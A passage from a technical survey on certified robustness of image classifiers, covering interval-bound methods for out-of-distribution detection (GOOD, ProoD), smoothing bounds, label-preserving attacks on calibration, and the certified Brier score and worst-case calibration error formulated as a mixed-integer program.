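The network's raw outputs, before the softmax, are its logits f₁ to f_K. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_k) gives the score of class k as

1 / Σ_l exp(−(f_k − f_l))

The softmax score of a class depends only on differences between logits. If U_kl is an upper bound on f_k − f_l over the whole ball, the score of class k cannot exceed 1/Σ_l exp(−U_kl), where U_kk = 0. The confidence is the largest score, so its upper bound is the maximum of this expression over all k. The bound has to cover every class because an attacker can succeed by making the classifier confident in any of them.

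With three classes and U = 1 for every pair of different classes, the cap on confidence is 1/(1 + 2e⁻¹) ≈ 0.58. With U = 3 it is 0.91, and with U = 0 it is 1/3, the lowest confidence possible for three classes. With ten classes and U = 1, the cap is 0.23, close to the guarantee for the chimpanzee.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compute each U_kl by subtracting the two classes' weights in the last layer before applying the interval rule. Bounding the two logits separately and then subtracting would loosen the bound, as in the two-neuron example. The cap is still somewhat loose because it assumes that all the differences for a class can reach their limits at the same perturbed image.

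### Training the cap down

The upper bound on a classifier's confidence is useless without special training. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the mean upper bound on unfamiliar images was 100.0%. GOOD therefore penalises large logit differences on unfamiliar images during training.

The penalty uses m, the largest of all the U_kl. Every term in the sum is at least exp(−m), so the confidence is at most exp(m)/K. In the three-class example this looser limit is 0.91 instead of 0.58, but both limits are lowest when all logits are equal throughout the ball. Early in training m can be so large that it would swamp the ordinary loss, so the penalty includes a logarithm:

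penalty = log(m²/2 + 1)

The penalty is close to m²/2 for small m, but only about 13 when m is 1,000. The total loss is the usual classification loss on labelled images plus a weight times the average penalty on unfamiliar ones. Both ε and the weight have to be increased gradually during training. On the harder datasets, adding the full penalty at once made the network give equal scores to every input, and it did not recover.

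The unfamiliar images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs. It includes objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on those also lowers confidence on CIFAR-10 images. The researchers therefore tried applying the worst-case penalty only to the unfamiliar images with the lowest penalties in each batch, such as the lowest 80%. The rest got the same penalty with ε = 0.

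### Results for GOOD

The table gives results for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The worst-case penalty covered all unfamiliar images for the first two and 80% for CIFAR-10. The accuracy in brackets is for the same network design with ordinary training.

| Training set and radius | Accuracy | Unfamiliar images | AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Mean cap |
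|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | Clothing | 100.0% | 78.0% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | Letters | 99.0% | 3.3% | 99.2% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | 96.3% (95.5%) | CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 97.3% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 90.1% (90.1%) | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 42.3% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 90.1% (90.1%) | SVHN | 94.0% | 38.0% | 67.5% |

None of these unfamiliar sets appeared in training, so the guarantees extend to new kinds of image. The guarantees are strong for house numbers but almost absent for letters, even though the digit network separates unmodified letters from digits very well.

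The CIFAR-10 figures are below the 50% that random scores would give, but they still improve on outlier exposure, whose AUC against CIFAR-100 fell to 11.0% under attack. They are so low because the network's mean confidence on CIFAR-10 images is only 64.1%, about the same as the mean upper bound on its confidence for unfamiliar images.

This also makes the network poorly calibrated. It is right 90.1% of the time, and ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence, so its ECE is at least 0.26. The ordinary network is overconfident, with a gap of 0.05. Multiplying all the logits by a constant could raise the confidences again, but it would also raise the caps.

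Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as almost nothing, which is true for their network design. A standard 18-layer residual network reaches 95.0% on CIFAR-10, so the restriction to shallow networks lowers accuracy by about five points. Certifying the labels of familiar images lowers accuracy much more. Interval training for that purpose reached 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at the slightly smaller radius of 2/255.

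### ProoD: a separate discriminator

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of this cost by moving the certified part out of the classifier. Their method, ProoD, adds a small discriminator that estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. If the ordinary classifier gives class y the score s_y, the combined score is

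q · s_y + (1 − q)/K

When q is near 1, the classifier's scores pass through almost unchanged. When q is near 0, every class gets about 1/K. Since s_y is at most 1, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · q_max

where q_max is the discriminator's certified upper limit. With ten classes and q_max = 0.30, the cap is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37, however badly the attack has misled the classifier.

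Interval propagation now has to pass only through the five-layer discriminator, so the classifier can have any architecture. The discriminator has a single output, whereas GOOD has to bound K² logit differences for K classes. Using GOOD's code and settings, Meinke and colleagues could not get above 25% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Mixing the classifier's output with equal scores for all classes never changes the order of the classes, so the combined system predicts the same labels as the classifier alone.

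The researchers first train the discriminator, using its ordinary output on familiar images and its interval upper bound on unfamiliar ones. They then freeze it and train the classifier with outlier exposure, using the combined formula. The classifier does most of the detection on unmodified images, and the discriminator limits the effect of an attack. Alone, the discriminator separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUC of only 62.9%.

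These CIFAR-10 results use radius 0.01 and the same new collection of unfamiliar training images for every method:

| Method | Accuracy | AUC, CIFAR-100 | Guaranteed AUC, CIFAR-100 | Guaranteed AUC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GOOD (80%) | 87.4% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD gives guarantees similar to GOOD's overall and keeps the accuracy of an ordinary network. When trained on CIFAR-100, it had an accuracy of 77.2%, against 77.4% for ordinary training, but its guaranteed AUCs against photographs were only 17% to 23%. On full-size ImageNet photographs of animals, its accuracy was 97.3% and its guaranteed AUCs against flowers, aircraft and cars were 58% to 67%. In all these tests, the AUCs under attack were within 1.4 points of the guaranteed ones, so a tighter bounding method could hardly improve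 the guarantees.

At a fixed threshold, the guarantees are weaker than the AUCs suggest. Before training the classifier, the researchers add a constant to the discriminator's logit, because its estimates of q are otherwise too low for familiar images. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds of "familiar" by about 20. This raises a q_max of 0.30 to 0.90 and the cap from 0.37 to 0.91. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ProoD could guarantee rejecting only 0.1% of CIFAR-100 images and no SVHN images. Attacks succeeded almost as often as the guarantees allow.

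*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that certified defences cannot yet compete with adversarial training at the common radius of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues' comparison suggests the opposite for detection. At that radius, attacks reduced the AUCs of two adversarially trained detectors against CIFAR-100 to about 1%, while ProoD still guaranteed 39.2%. However, all three had trained at radius 0.01, so the comparison tests how well they extend to larger perturbations, not how well each could perform at 8/255.

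ProoD also limits confidence far from the training data, where the confidence of ordinary ReLU networks tends towards 1. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs are never negative. Multiplying an image's pixel values by an ever larger factor makes at least one of those inputs grow without limit, under a condition that held in every case the researchers checked. This drives q to 0 and the confidence to 1/K.

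### Interval bounds and smoothing bounds

Unlike randomized smoothing, interval bounds are deterministic, so they need no noisy copies of the input and have no failure probability. They also apply to the network itself rather than to its average over noise. In practice, however, the network must be specially trained, while smoothing can start from any network. ProoD lies in between because its discriminator can be attached to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier, but the upper bound on confidence holds only for the combined model.

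Interval bounds also measure a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel value, whereas smoothing uses its ℓ2 norm. A change of at most ε to each of d pixel values can have an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√d. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values, ε = 0.01 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.55. If the highest average score is 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the mean bound caps the confidence at about 0.61. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph with the same average score, the radius is 3.9, and even σ = 1 gives a cap above 0.99. Smoothing is therefore a poor way to certify small changes to every pixel of a large image. Conversely, an interval certificate at ε = 0.01 covers all ℓ2 perturbations only up to a radius of 0.01.

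Interval propagation can also give the lower limits needed for calibration, since the score of class k is at least 1/Σ_l exp(U_lk). GOOD and ProoD do not train for these limits, and getting useful ones on familiar images would cause much of the accuracy loss that both methods avoid.

### Later bounds on detection scores

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) derived a confidence cap from smoothing. If the top average score p is above one half, the confidence stays below p + √(2/π)·Φ⁻¹(p) for perturbations smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The second term is the simple slope limit of Salman and colleagues multiplied by the label radius. The resulting bound is weak. At p = 0.6 it is 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the mean bound, and above about p = 0.66 it exceeds 1 and so places no limit on the confidence.

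It also leaves out averages of one half or less, where a good detector should place unfamiliar images. Franco and colleagues give images in that range a score of zero, so their "guaranteed" ℓ2 AUC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 is not a worst-case figure and cannot be compared with the interval results. The mean bound does cover these averages. For example, an average of 0.2 cannot rise above 0.37 under a perturbation of size σ/2.

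Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, let the classifier abstain when its uncertainty is high. They instead certify a radius within which it either keeps its label or abstains. On CIFAR-10, this radius was up to 20.93% larger than without abstention.

In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) extend smoothing to anomaly scores with no upper limit. Because the average of such scores can be unreliable, they bound a percentile of the score under noise instead. After a perturbation of size r, the p-th percentile stays between the percentiles Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± r/σ) of the original scores. For r = σ, the new median lies between the old 16th and 84th percentiles. A high score means "unfamiliar", so the lower limit stops an attacker from hiding an anomaly. They estimate the limits by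 sampling, with α = 0.001, and convert them to a distance that allows for shifts in time. The converted radius is zero for series that vary too much within the permitted shift.

Strong noise may also hide the anomaly a detector is meant to find. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports this as a major limitation of smoothing in its tests on product photographs, where the anomalies are defects.

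An undefended classifier's confidence is still easy to manipulate. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255 and reduced the AUC of its softmax confidence to 3.76%. Their defence, which combines the median score over 25 noisy copies of the input with a measure of the score's stability, raised the AUC to 52.65%, though this figure was measured under attack and is not a certified bound.

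## Attacks on calibration and the certified Brier score, 2021–2025

Limits on each prediction's confidence are not enough to determine how large a dataset's calibration error can become, because that error also depends on which predictions are right. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions with confidence 0.8 and eight are right, so its ECE is 0, and no perturbation within the radius can push a confidence below 0.7 or above 0.9. Raising all ten to 0.9 gives an ECE of 0.10. Lowering the eight right ones to 0.7 and raising the two wrong ones to 0.9 puts the two groups in separate bins if the bins have width 0.1. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.3 and 0.9, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.

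### The first label-preserving attack

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. ACE pushes correctly classified images towards the boundary between classes to lower their confidence, and pushes wrongly classified images away from it to raise theirs.

The algorithm computes how the confidence changes with each pixel value, then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε to lower the confidence if the prediction is right, or raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the shift changes the predicted label, the algorithm halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it leaves the image unchanged, so accuracy stays the same.

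Galil and El-Yaniv also give the example of a company that lends to the applicants its classifier is most confident will repay. An attacker could raise that confidence for applicants who will default and lower it for those who will repay.

They tested the attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) with 76.01% accuracy, the attack with ε = 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the Brier score from 0.336 to 0.718. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all classes, so it is not comparable with the top-label version. For EfficientNet-B0, the attack with the same ε made almost all of the 20% most confident predictions wrong, while the network's overall accuracy was still 77.67%.

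A shift of 0.005 is about 1.3 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Even ε = 0.0005 raised the ResNet-50's score to 0.562, but that shift is an eighth of a level, and saving the image in such a file would round it away. An attacker would need to feed the altered numbers directly to the network.

These results assume full access to the network. Galil and El-Yaniv also ran the attack with access only to the predicted labels, using ten other networks to work out the direction of the shift. With ε = 0.05, this roughly doubled the Brier score of some networks. Averaging several networks helped somewhat, and larger ensembles helped more. Even so, the full-access attack at ε = 0.005 raised the Brier score of an ensemble of ten from 0.314 to 0.678.

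The main practical obstacle is that the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could use another accurate classifier in place of the true labels. An attacker may also not need the labels, for instance if the aim is to raise the lender's confidence in every approval.

### Four variants

Emde and colleagues generalise the attack with an objective that has two settings, η and ω:

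maximise η · L(f(x + γ), ω), subject to ‖γ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + γ) = F(x)

Here γ is the perturbation, F gives the predicted label, and L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the score for class ω. ω is either the true label y or the predicted label ŷ. The attack lowers the score for ω when η = +1 and raises it when η = −1.

Setting ω = ŷ moves all confidences in the same direction and does not require the true labels. Setting ω = y affects correct and wrong predictions differently. With η = +1, correct predictions lose confidence and wrong ones usually gain it, much as in the original ACE attack. Wrong predictions do not always gain confidence, because the score taken from the true class may go to a third class instead of the predicted one.

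The attack takes up to 100 small steps and stops before a step that would change the label. Emde and colleagues ran it on ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of two networks, an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Adversarial training fits a network to images perturbed to cause errors. The radii limit the change to each pixel value. The figures are ECEs in percent, computed with an equal number of predictions in each bin.

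| Training | Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 3.06 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Ordinary | Lower true class (+1, y) | 18.79 | 47.23 | 46.92 |
| Ordinary | Raise true class (−1, y) | 2.49 | 1.06 | 10.62 |
| Ordinary | Lower predicted class (+1, ŷ) | 11.87 | 25.17 | 27.84 |
| Ordinary | Raise predicted class (−1, ŷ) | 5.19 | 23.72 | 23.73 |
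| Adversarial | None | 20.69 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Adversarial | Lower true class (+1, y) | 23.51 | 11.62 | 12.21 |
| Adversarial | Raise true class (−1, y) | 21.84 | 7.36 | 8.51 |
| Adversarial | Lower predicted class (+1, ŷ) | 25.59 | 13.54 | 14.28 |
| Adversarial | Raise predicted class (−1, ŷ) | 11.92 | 0.91 | 3.42 |

The largest increase, from 3.70% to 47.23%, is for the ordinary ImageNet network at radius 2/255. The slightly lower figure at 3/255 cannot be the true worst case, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 3/255. The attack maximises the loss on each image rather than the calibration error of the dataset, so it can miss more harmful combinations of perturbations. All the figures under attack are therefore lower bounds on the worst-case calibration error.

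Some attack variants improve calibration. Raising the predicted class's score reduces the adversarially trained ImageNet network's calibration error from 9.03% to 0.91%, which suggests that the network was underconfident before the attack. Underconfidence would also explain why lowering every confidence harms this network most.

For the ordinary ImageNet network, raising the true class's score lowers the error at 2/255 but increases it to 10.62% at 3/255, probably because the stronger attack separates right from wrong predictions too well. For example, if nearly all predictions with confidence 0.4 are wrong, that confidence is far too high.

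Emde and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems monitor calibration as well as accuracy, and may withdraw a classifier when either changes unexpectedly. An attacker could therefore cause a costly shutdown even by improving the classifier's calibration.

### Does adversarial training help?

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation* found no significant benefit from adversarial training. At ε = 0.005, the attack raised the Brier score of an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 from 0.337 to 0.790, and that of the ordinary version from 0.322 to 0.815. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training concentrates on large perturbations that change the label, while ACE needs only small ones. But the training method they tested uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images, so this was a weak test of training meant to resist attacks.

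*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives a reason to expect adversarial training to hinder attacks that lower confidence. Predictions become less certain near the boundary between classes, and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach.

The ImageNet results of Emde and colleagues are consistent with this argument. At radius 2/255, lowering the predicted class's score adds 21.5 percentage points to the ordinary network's calibration error but only 4.5 points to the adversarially trained network's. On CIFAR-10, the increases are 8.8 and 4.9 points. However, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a calibration error of 20.69% before any attack, higher than the ordinary network's under the strongest attack tried.

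### Attacks through queries alone

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) attacked classifiers by repeatedly querying them and observing the scores. Their underconfidence attack closes the gap between the two highest scores, and their overconfidence attack pushes the highest score towards 1. Their maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence attack to correct predictions and the overconfidence attack to incorrect ones. A fourth attack moves each confidence towards a random target.

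On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy had an ECE of 0.052 before the attacks. The underconfidence attack raised it to 0.540, the random attack to 0.558 and the maximum miscalibration attack to 0.606. The last took an average of 73 queries per image. The overconfidence attack raised ECE to only 0.124, because an accurate classifier has few wrong predictions to make overconfident. Raising confidence also took more queries. When confidence was near 0.9, lowering it by ten percentage points took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it took 36.5.

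Obadinma and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can push the ECE above 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. In the worst case, every wrong prediction has confidence 1 and every correct prediction has the lowest possible confidence, 1/K. The wrong predictions then contribute 1 − q to the ECE and the correct ones contribute q(1 − 1/K). The sum is 1 − q/K, or 0.991 for this network.

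They attribute the gap between 0.606 and this limit to the small number of attack steps, but the attack's design probably matters more. The attack stops changing a correct prediction once the top two scores are almost equal, at 0.5 each if the other classes have no weight. Reaching the limit would require a tie among all 100 classes. If every correct prediction ended at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured value.

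These attacks are also harder to detect than ones that change the label. On CIFAR-100, one standard detector separated ordinary adversarial images from clean ones with an AUC of 90.1%, but its AUC for the maximum miscalibration attack was 54.5%, little better than guessing. The AUC of the best of the three detectors tested fell from 99.8% to 89.4%.

Keeping the label fixed is harder when the attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applies the same idea to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using the connections between them. The attacker changes whole connections, and a single change can flip the label if the top two scores are close. Many attempts to lower confidence therefore failed without changing any connections, mainly for predictions with confidence around 0.55.

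### From the workshop paper to ICLR

Emde, Pinto and colleagues were the first to turn bounds on individual confidences into worst-case figures for a dataset, in *Certified Calibration* (2023), presented at an ICML workshop on adversarial machine learning. The paper already contained the four attack variants with the same results, the certified Brier score and a numerical method for estimating the worst-case ECE.

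In May 2024 Emde and colleagues posted a longer paper, *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. They revised it in February 2025 and presented it at ICLR that April. Its main addition to the workshop paper is a method for training classifiers with better certified calibration.

### The two certificates

Certified calibration starts from two certificates for each input xₙ. Both must hold for every perturbation γ of size at most R:

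1. The label is constant: F(xₙ + γ) = F(xₙ).
2. The confidence is bounded: lₙ ≤ z(xₙ + γ) ≤ uₙ.

Any method that provides both certificates can be used. Emde and colleagues use Gaussian smoothing. They take the first certificate from the label radius of Cohen and colleagues and the second from either the mean bound or the CDF bound.

These certificates apply to smoothed classifiers and limit the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, while the attacks in the table target ordinary networks and limit the change to each pixel value. A change of 2/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph has an ℓ2 norm of 3.04, slightly above the largest radius that Emde and colleagues certify. Their certified figures therefore do not apply directly to the rise to 47.23%.

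### The certified Brier score

The certified Brier score (CBS) is the largest top-label Brier score possible when each confidence zₙ lies between lₙ and uₙ. To find it, move each correct prediction to its lower bound and each wrong one to its upper bound:

CBS = (1/N) · Σₙ [cₙ(1 − lₙ)² + (1 − cₙ)uₙ²]

As before, cₙ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The proof uses the label certificate, which fixes every cₙ, so each squared error depends only on its own confidence and can be maximized separately. For a correct prediction, the error (1 − z)² decreases as z rises, so it is largest at l. For a wrong prediction, the error z² increases with z, so it is largest at u.

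(The appendix of the ICLR version leaves out the l when it states the worst-case confidences. The workshop version has it.)

Take three predictions and apply the mean bound at R = 0.5σ, ignoring sampling error:

| Confidence | Correct? | Bounds | Squared error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.010 | (1 − 0.78)² = 0.048 |
| 0.80 | yes | 0.63 to 0.91 | 0.040 | (1 − 0.63)² = 0.137 |
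| 0.70 | no | 0.51 to 0.85 | 0.490 | 0.85² = 0.723 |

The Brier score is 0.18 before the perturbation and the CBS is 0.30. Moving all three confidences in the same direction gives a score below the CBS. Raising them to their upper bounds gives 0.24, and lowering them gives 0.15, which is better than the original score because the wrong prediction becomes less confident.

The certified Brier score (CBS) is the exact maximum of the Brier score over all confidences within the bounds, but a real attack may not reach it because the bounds assume the worst possible base classifier.

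Even when the labels are fixed and accuracy cannot change, a change in the Brier score can reflect more than calibration, contrary to what the workshop paper states. The score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term, which is smaller when confidence separates right from wrong predictions better. In the opening example, the attack raises the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.234. The calibration term rises from zero to 0.234, while the second term falls from 0.16 to zero because confidence now separates right from wrong predictions perfectly, although the wrong ones have the higher confidence. The 0.074 increase in the Brier score therefore understates the damage to calibration.

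### Results by radius and noise level

Emde and colleagues computed the certified Brier score for Cohen and colleagues' smoothed networks, using the same sampling settings as Kumar and colleagues. They used the mean bound on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. At each radius, they included only the images whose label they could certify at that radius.

On both datasets, the certified Brier score (CBS) of networks with little noise roughly doubled between radius 0 and radius 0.25, while that of networks with more noise grew by less than 50%. Much of this difference comes from the mean bound, whose width depends on the ratio of the radius R to the noise level σ.

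More noise also makes the images harder to classify, so networks with a small σ have the better CBS at small radii and lose their lead as the radius grows. The crossover is visible in exact figures that Emde and colleagues give for ImageNet networks trained with the method of Salman and colleagues, this time with the tighter CDF bound:

| Noise level σ | R = 0.05 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 2.0 | R = 3.0 |
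|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.322 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.234 | 0.352 | – | – |
| 1.0 | 0.197 | 0.228 | 0.271 | 0.403 | 0.663 |

A dash marks a radius above 3.8σ, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify. The networks differ in both the noise level and the size of the attacks used in training, but two CIFAR-10 networks whose training settings differ only in σ show the same pattern. At radius 0.05, the CBS is 0.155 for σ = 0.25 and 0.190 for σ = 0.5. At radius 0.5, the order reverses, with 0.290 for σ = 0.25 and 0.235 for σ = 0.5.

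A low CBS can come with low certified accuracy. At radius 0.5, the ImageNet networks with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 differ in CBS by only 0.006, which is too little to mean much with at most 500 images. Their certified accuracies are 52.8% and 38.6%, so the network with less noise is the better choice at this radius.

Always reporting a confidence of 0.5, regardless of the classifier's output, gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 under any attack. A CBS above 0.25 is therefore a weaker guarantee than this constant prediction gives. By that standard, the ImageNet certificate for σ = 0.25 is already uninformative at radius 0.5, while the certificate for σ = 1.0 is still useful at radius 0.5 but not at radius 1.0.

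## The worst-case calibration error as an optimization problem, 2023–2025

The certified Brier score (CBS) has a simple formula because each prediction adds its own squared error, whatever the other predictions do. The ECE compares averages within bins, so the effect of one confidence depends on which other predictions share its bin. In their workshop paper, Emde and colleagues define the certified calibration error (CCE) as the largest ECE that perturbations within the radius can cause on a dataset:

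CCE = max ECE(z(x₁ + γ₁), …, z(x_N + γ_N)), subject to ‖γₙ‖₂ ≤ R for every n

The attacker can choose a different perturbation γₙ for each input. The labels are certified, so the perturbations can change only the confidences. The definition leaves out inputs on which the smoothed classifier abstains, because an abstention has no well-defined confidence.

Emde and colleagues search for the N confidences, one between lₙ and uₙ for each prediction, that make the ECE as large as possible. These intervals contain every confidence that a permitted perturbation can produce, so the resulting maximum is at least as large as the largest ECE those perturbations can cause. Searching over perturbed images instead would be slow and would give no guarantee.

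### Why the Brier worst case is not enough

A first guess at the worst case is to reuse the confidences behind the CBS, with correct predictions at their lower bounds and wrong ones at their upper bounds. Emde and colleagues call these the Brier confidences.

Take two predictions and three bins, split at 1/3 and 2/3. The correct prediction has confidence bounds of 0.70 and 0.95, and the wrong one has bounds of 0.60 and 0.75. The Brier confidences are then 0.70 and 0.75, which both lie in the top bin. That bin has an accuracy of 0.5 and a mean confidence of 0.725, so the ECE is 0.225. Two other choices do more damage:

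| Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | Bins | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.75 | Shared | 0.225 | 0.326 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | Shared | 0.350 | 0.283 |
| 0.70 | Just under 2/3 | Separate | 0.483 | 0.267 |

The ECE rises down the table while the Brier score falls. In the first row, the correct prediction is underconfident by 0.30 and the wrong one is overconfident by 0.75, and the two errors partly cancel because they share a bin. Raising the correct prediction's confidence to 0.95 removes most of this cancellation. Instead lowering the wrong prediction's confidence to just under 2/3 reduces its error but moves it to the middle bin, where no other error offsets it. The ECE is then (0.30 + 0.667)/2 ≈ 0.483, the largest value possible within these bounds.

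The example also shows why ordinary optimization methods work poorly here. With the correct prediction's confidence at 0.70, lowering the wrong prediction's confidence from 2/3 to just below it raises the ECE from 0.183 to 0.483. A method that follows the slope of the ECE can't detect this jump in advance. The confidence that maximizes the ECE for the correct prediction also depends on the wrong one. It is 0.95 if the two share a bin and 0.70 if they don't.

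### The mixed-integer program

The definition of the ECE weights each bin's gap by the number of predictions in it and divides by that same number when it takes averages. The two cancel, which leaves

ECE = (1/N) · Σₘ |Σₙ (cₙ − zₙ)|

where the inner sum runs over the predictions in bin m. The difference cₙ − zₙ between correctness (1 or 0) and confidence is the prediction's gap. It is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. Gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin and add up across bins.

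A confidence normally determines its own bin. Emde and colleagues separate the two choices by giving each prediction n and each bin m two variables:

- aₙₘ is 1 if prediction n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise.
- zₙₘ is the confidence that prediction n would have if it went into bin m.

The separate confidences are useful because the most harmful value can differ between bins. In the example, the wrong prediction can reach two bins, and its most harmful confidence is about 2/3 in one and 0.75 in the other. A problem that combines integer variables such as aₙₘ with continuous variables such as zₙₘ is called a mixed-integer program.

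Each zₙₘ has to respect both the certificate and the edges of the bin. Its lower limit is the larger of lₙ and the bin's lower edge, and its upper limit is the smaller of uₙ and the bin's upper edge. In the example, this gives

| Prediction | Bin 1 (0 to 1/3) | Bin 2 (1/3 to 2/3) | Bin 3 (2/3 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Out of reach | Out of reach | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Wrong | Out of reach | 0.60 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 0.75 |

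(The upper limit of 2/3 for the middle bin strictly belongs to the next bin. The program includes it, so its maximum is the value that the ECE approaches as the confidence nears the edge.)

The full program is

maximise (1/N) · ‖E(z)ᵀa‖₁

subject to a ∈ {0, 1}^(NM), Cᵀa = 1, Kᵀa = 0 and z ∈ S

Here a and z are vectors of all the aₙₘ and all the zₙₘ, with N·M entries each. The gap matrix E(z) has one row for every pair of a prediction and a bin, and one column for every bin. The row for prediction n and bin m contains the gap cₙ − zₙₘ in column m and zeros elsewhere. The product E(z)ᵀa therefore gives, for each bin, the sum of the gaps of the predictions assigned to it. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

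For the most harmful choice in the example, the assignments and the gap matrix are:

| Row | a | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, bin 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, bin 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, bin 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, bin 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, bin 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.667 | 0 |
| Wrong, bin 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |

Only the third and fifth rows count, because a is 0 in the others. The bin totals are 0, −0.667 and 0.30. Their absolute values sum to 0.967, and the ECE is half of that, 0.483. Moving the last 1 in the a column down a row puts both predictions in bin 3, where the total is 0.30 − 0.75 = −0.45 and the ECE is 0.225 again.

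(The signs matter. A worked example in the appendix of the ICLR paper prints the gaps of its wrong prediction as positive numbers, although the definition makes them negative. With positive signs, the errors of a correct and a wrong prediction in the same bin would add up instead of cancelling.)

One of the three constraints that keep the answer meaningful is unique assignment, Cᵀa = 1, which puts each prediction into exactly one bin. C has one column for each prediction, with ones in that prediction's M rows, so each entry of Cᵀa counts the bins assigned to one prediction.

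The confidence constraint, z ∈ S, keeps every zₙₘ within the limits above. If a bin is unreachable, the program sets the corresponding confidence to 0.

Without the valid-assignment constraint, Kᵀa = 0, that convention would make the result badly wrong. A correct prediction with confidence 0 has the largest possible gap, 1, as in the first two rows of the table. An unconstrained solver would put the correct prediction in bin 1 and the wrong one in bin 3 and get an ECE of (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. K has the same shape as C but has ones only in the rows for unreachable bins, so the constraint prevents any prediction from being assigned to a bin it can't reach.

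The assignments of predictions to bins make the program large. Once they are fixed, the total in each bin is largest in absolute value when its confidences are either all at their lower limits or all at their upper limits, so comparing two sums per bin is enough to find the maximum. But if each of 500 predictions can reach three bins, there are 3⁵⁰⁰ (more than 10²³⁸) possible assignments.

### Replacing whole numbers with a box and a sphere

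Standard exact methods for integer programs, such as branch and bound, solve a long series of simplified problems and are often too slow for thousands of variables. Letting each aₙₘ take any value between 0 and 1 and rounding at the end is faster, but the rounded solution may violate the constraints or be far from optimal.

Emde and colleagues adopt a third approach, which Wu and Ghanem (2016) proposed in *ℓp-Box ADMM*. It replaces the requirement that every entry of a be 0 or 1 with two continuous conditions. Every entry must lie between 0 and 1, which confines a to a box, and a must also lie on the sphere of radius √(NM)/2 centred on the point whose entries are all ½.

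Together the two conditions allow exactly the vectors of zeros and ones. Inside the box, every entry is within ½ of ½, so the squared distance from the centre is at most NM/4. It reaches that value only if every entry is 0 or 1. In the example, the six entries of a contribute 0.25 each if they are all 0 or 1, which gives the squared radius of 1.5. If one entry is 0.5, the squared distance is at most 1.25, and the point lies inside the sphere.

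The sphere meets the box only at the box's corners, so this adds no approximation. The problem is still not easy, because the surface of a sphere is not convex. The straight line between two points on the surface leaves it.

### The solver, step by step

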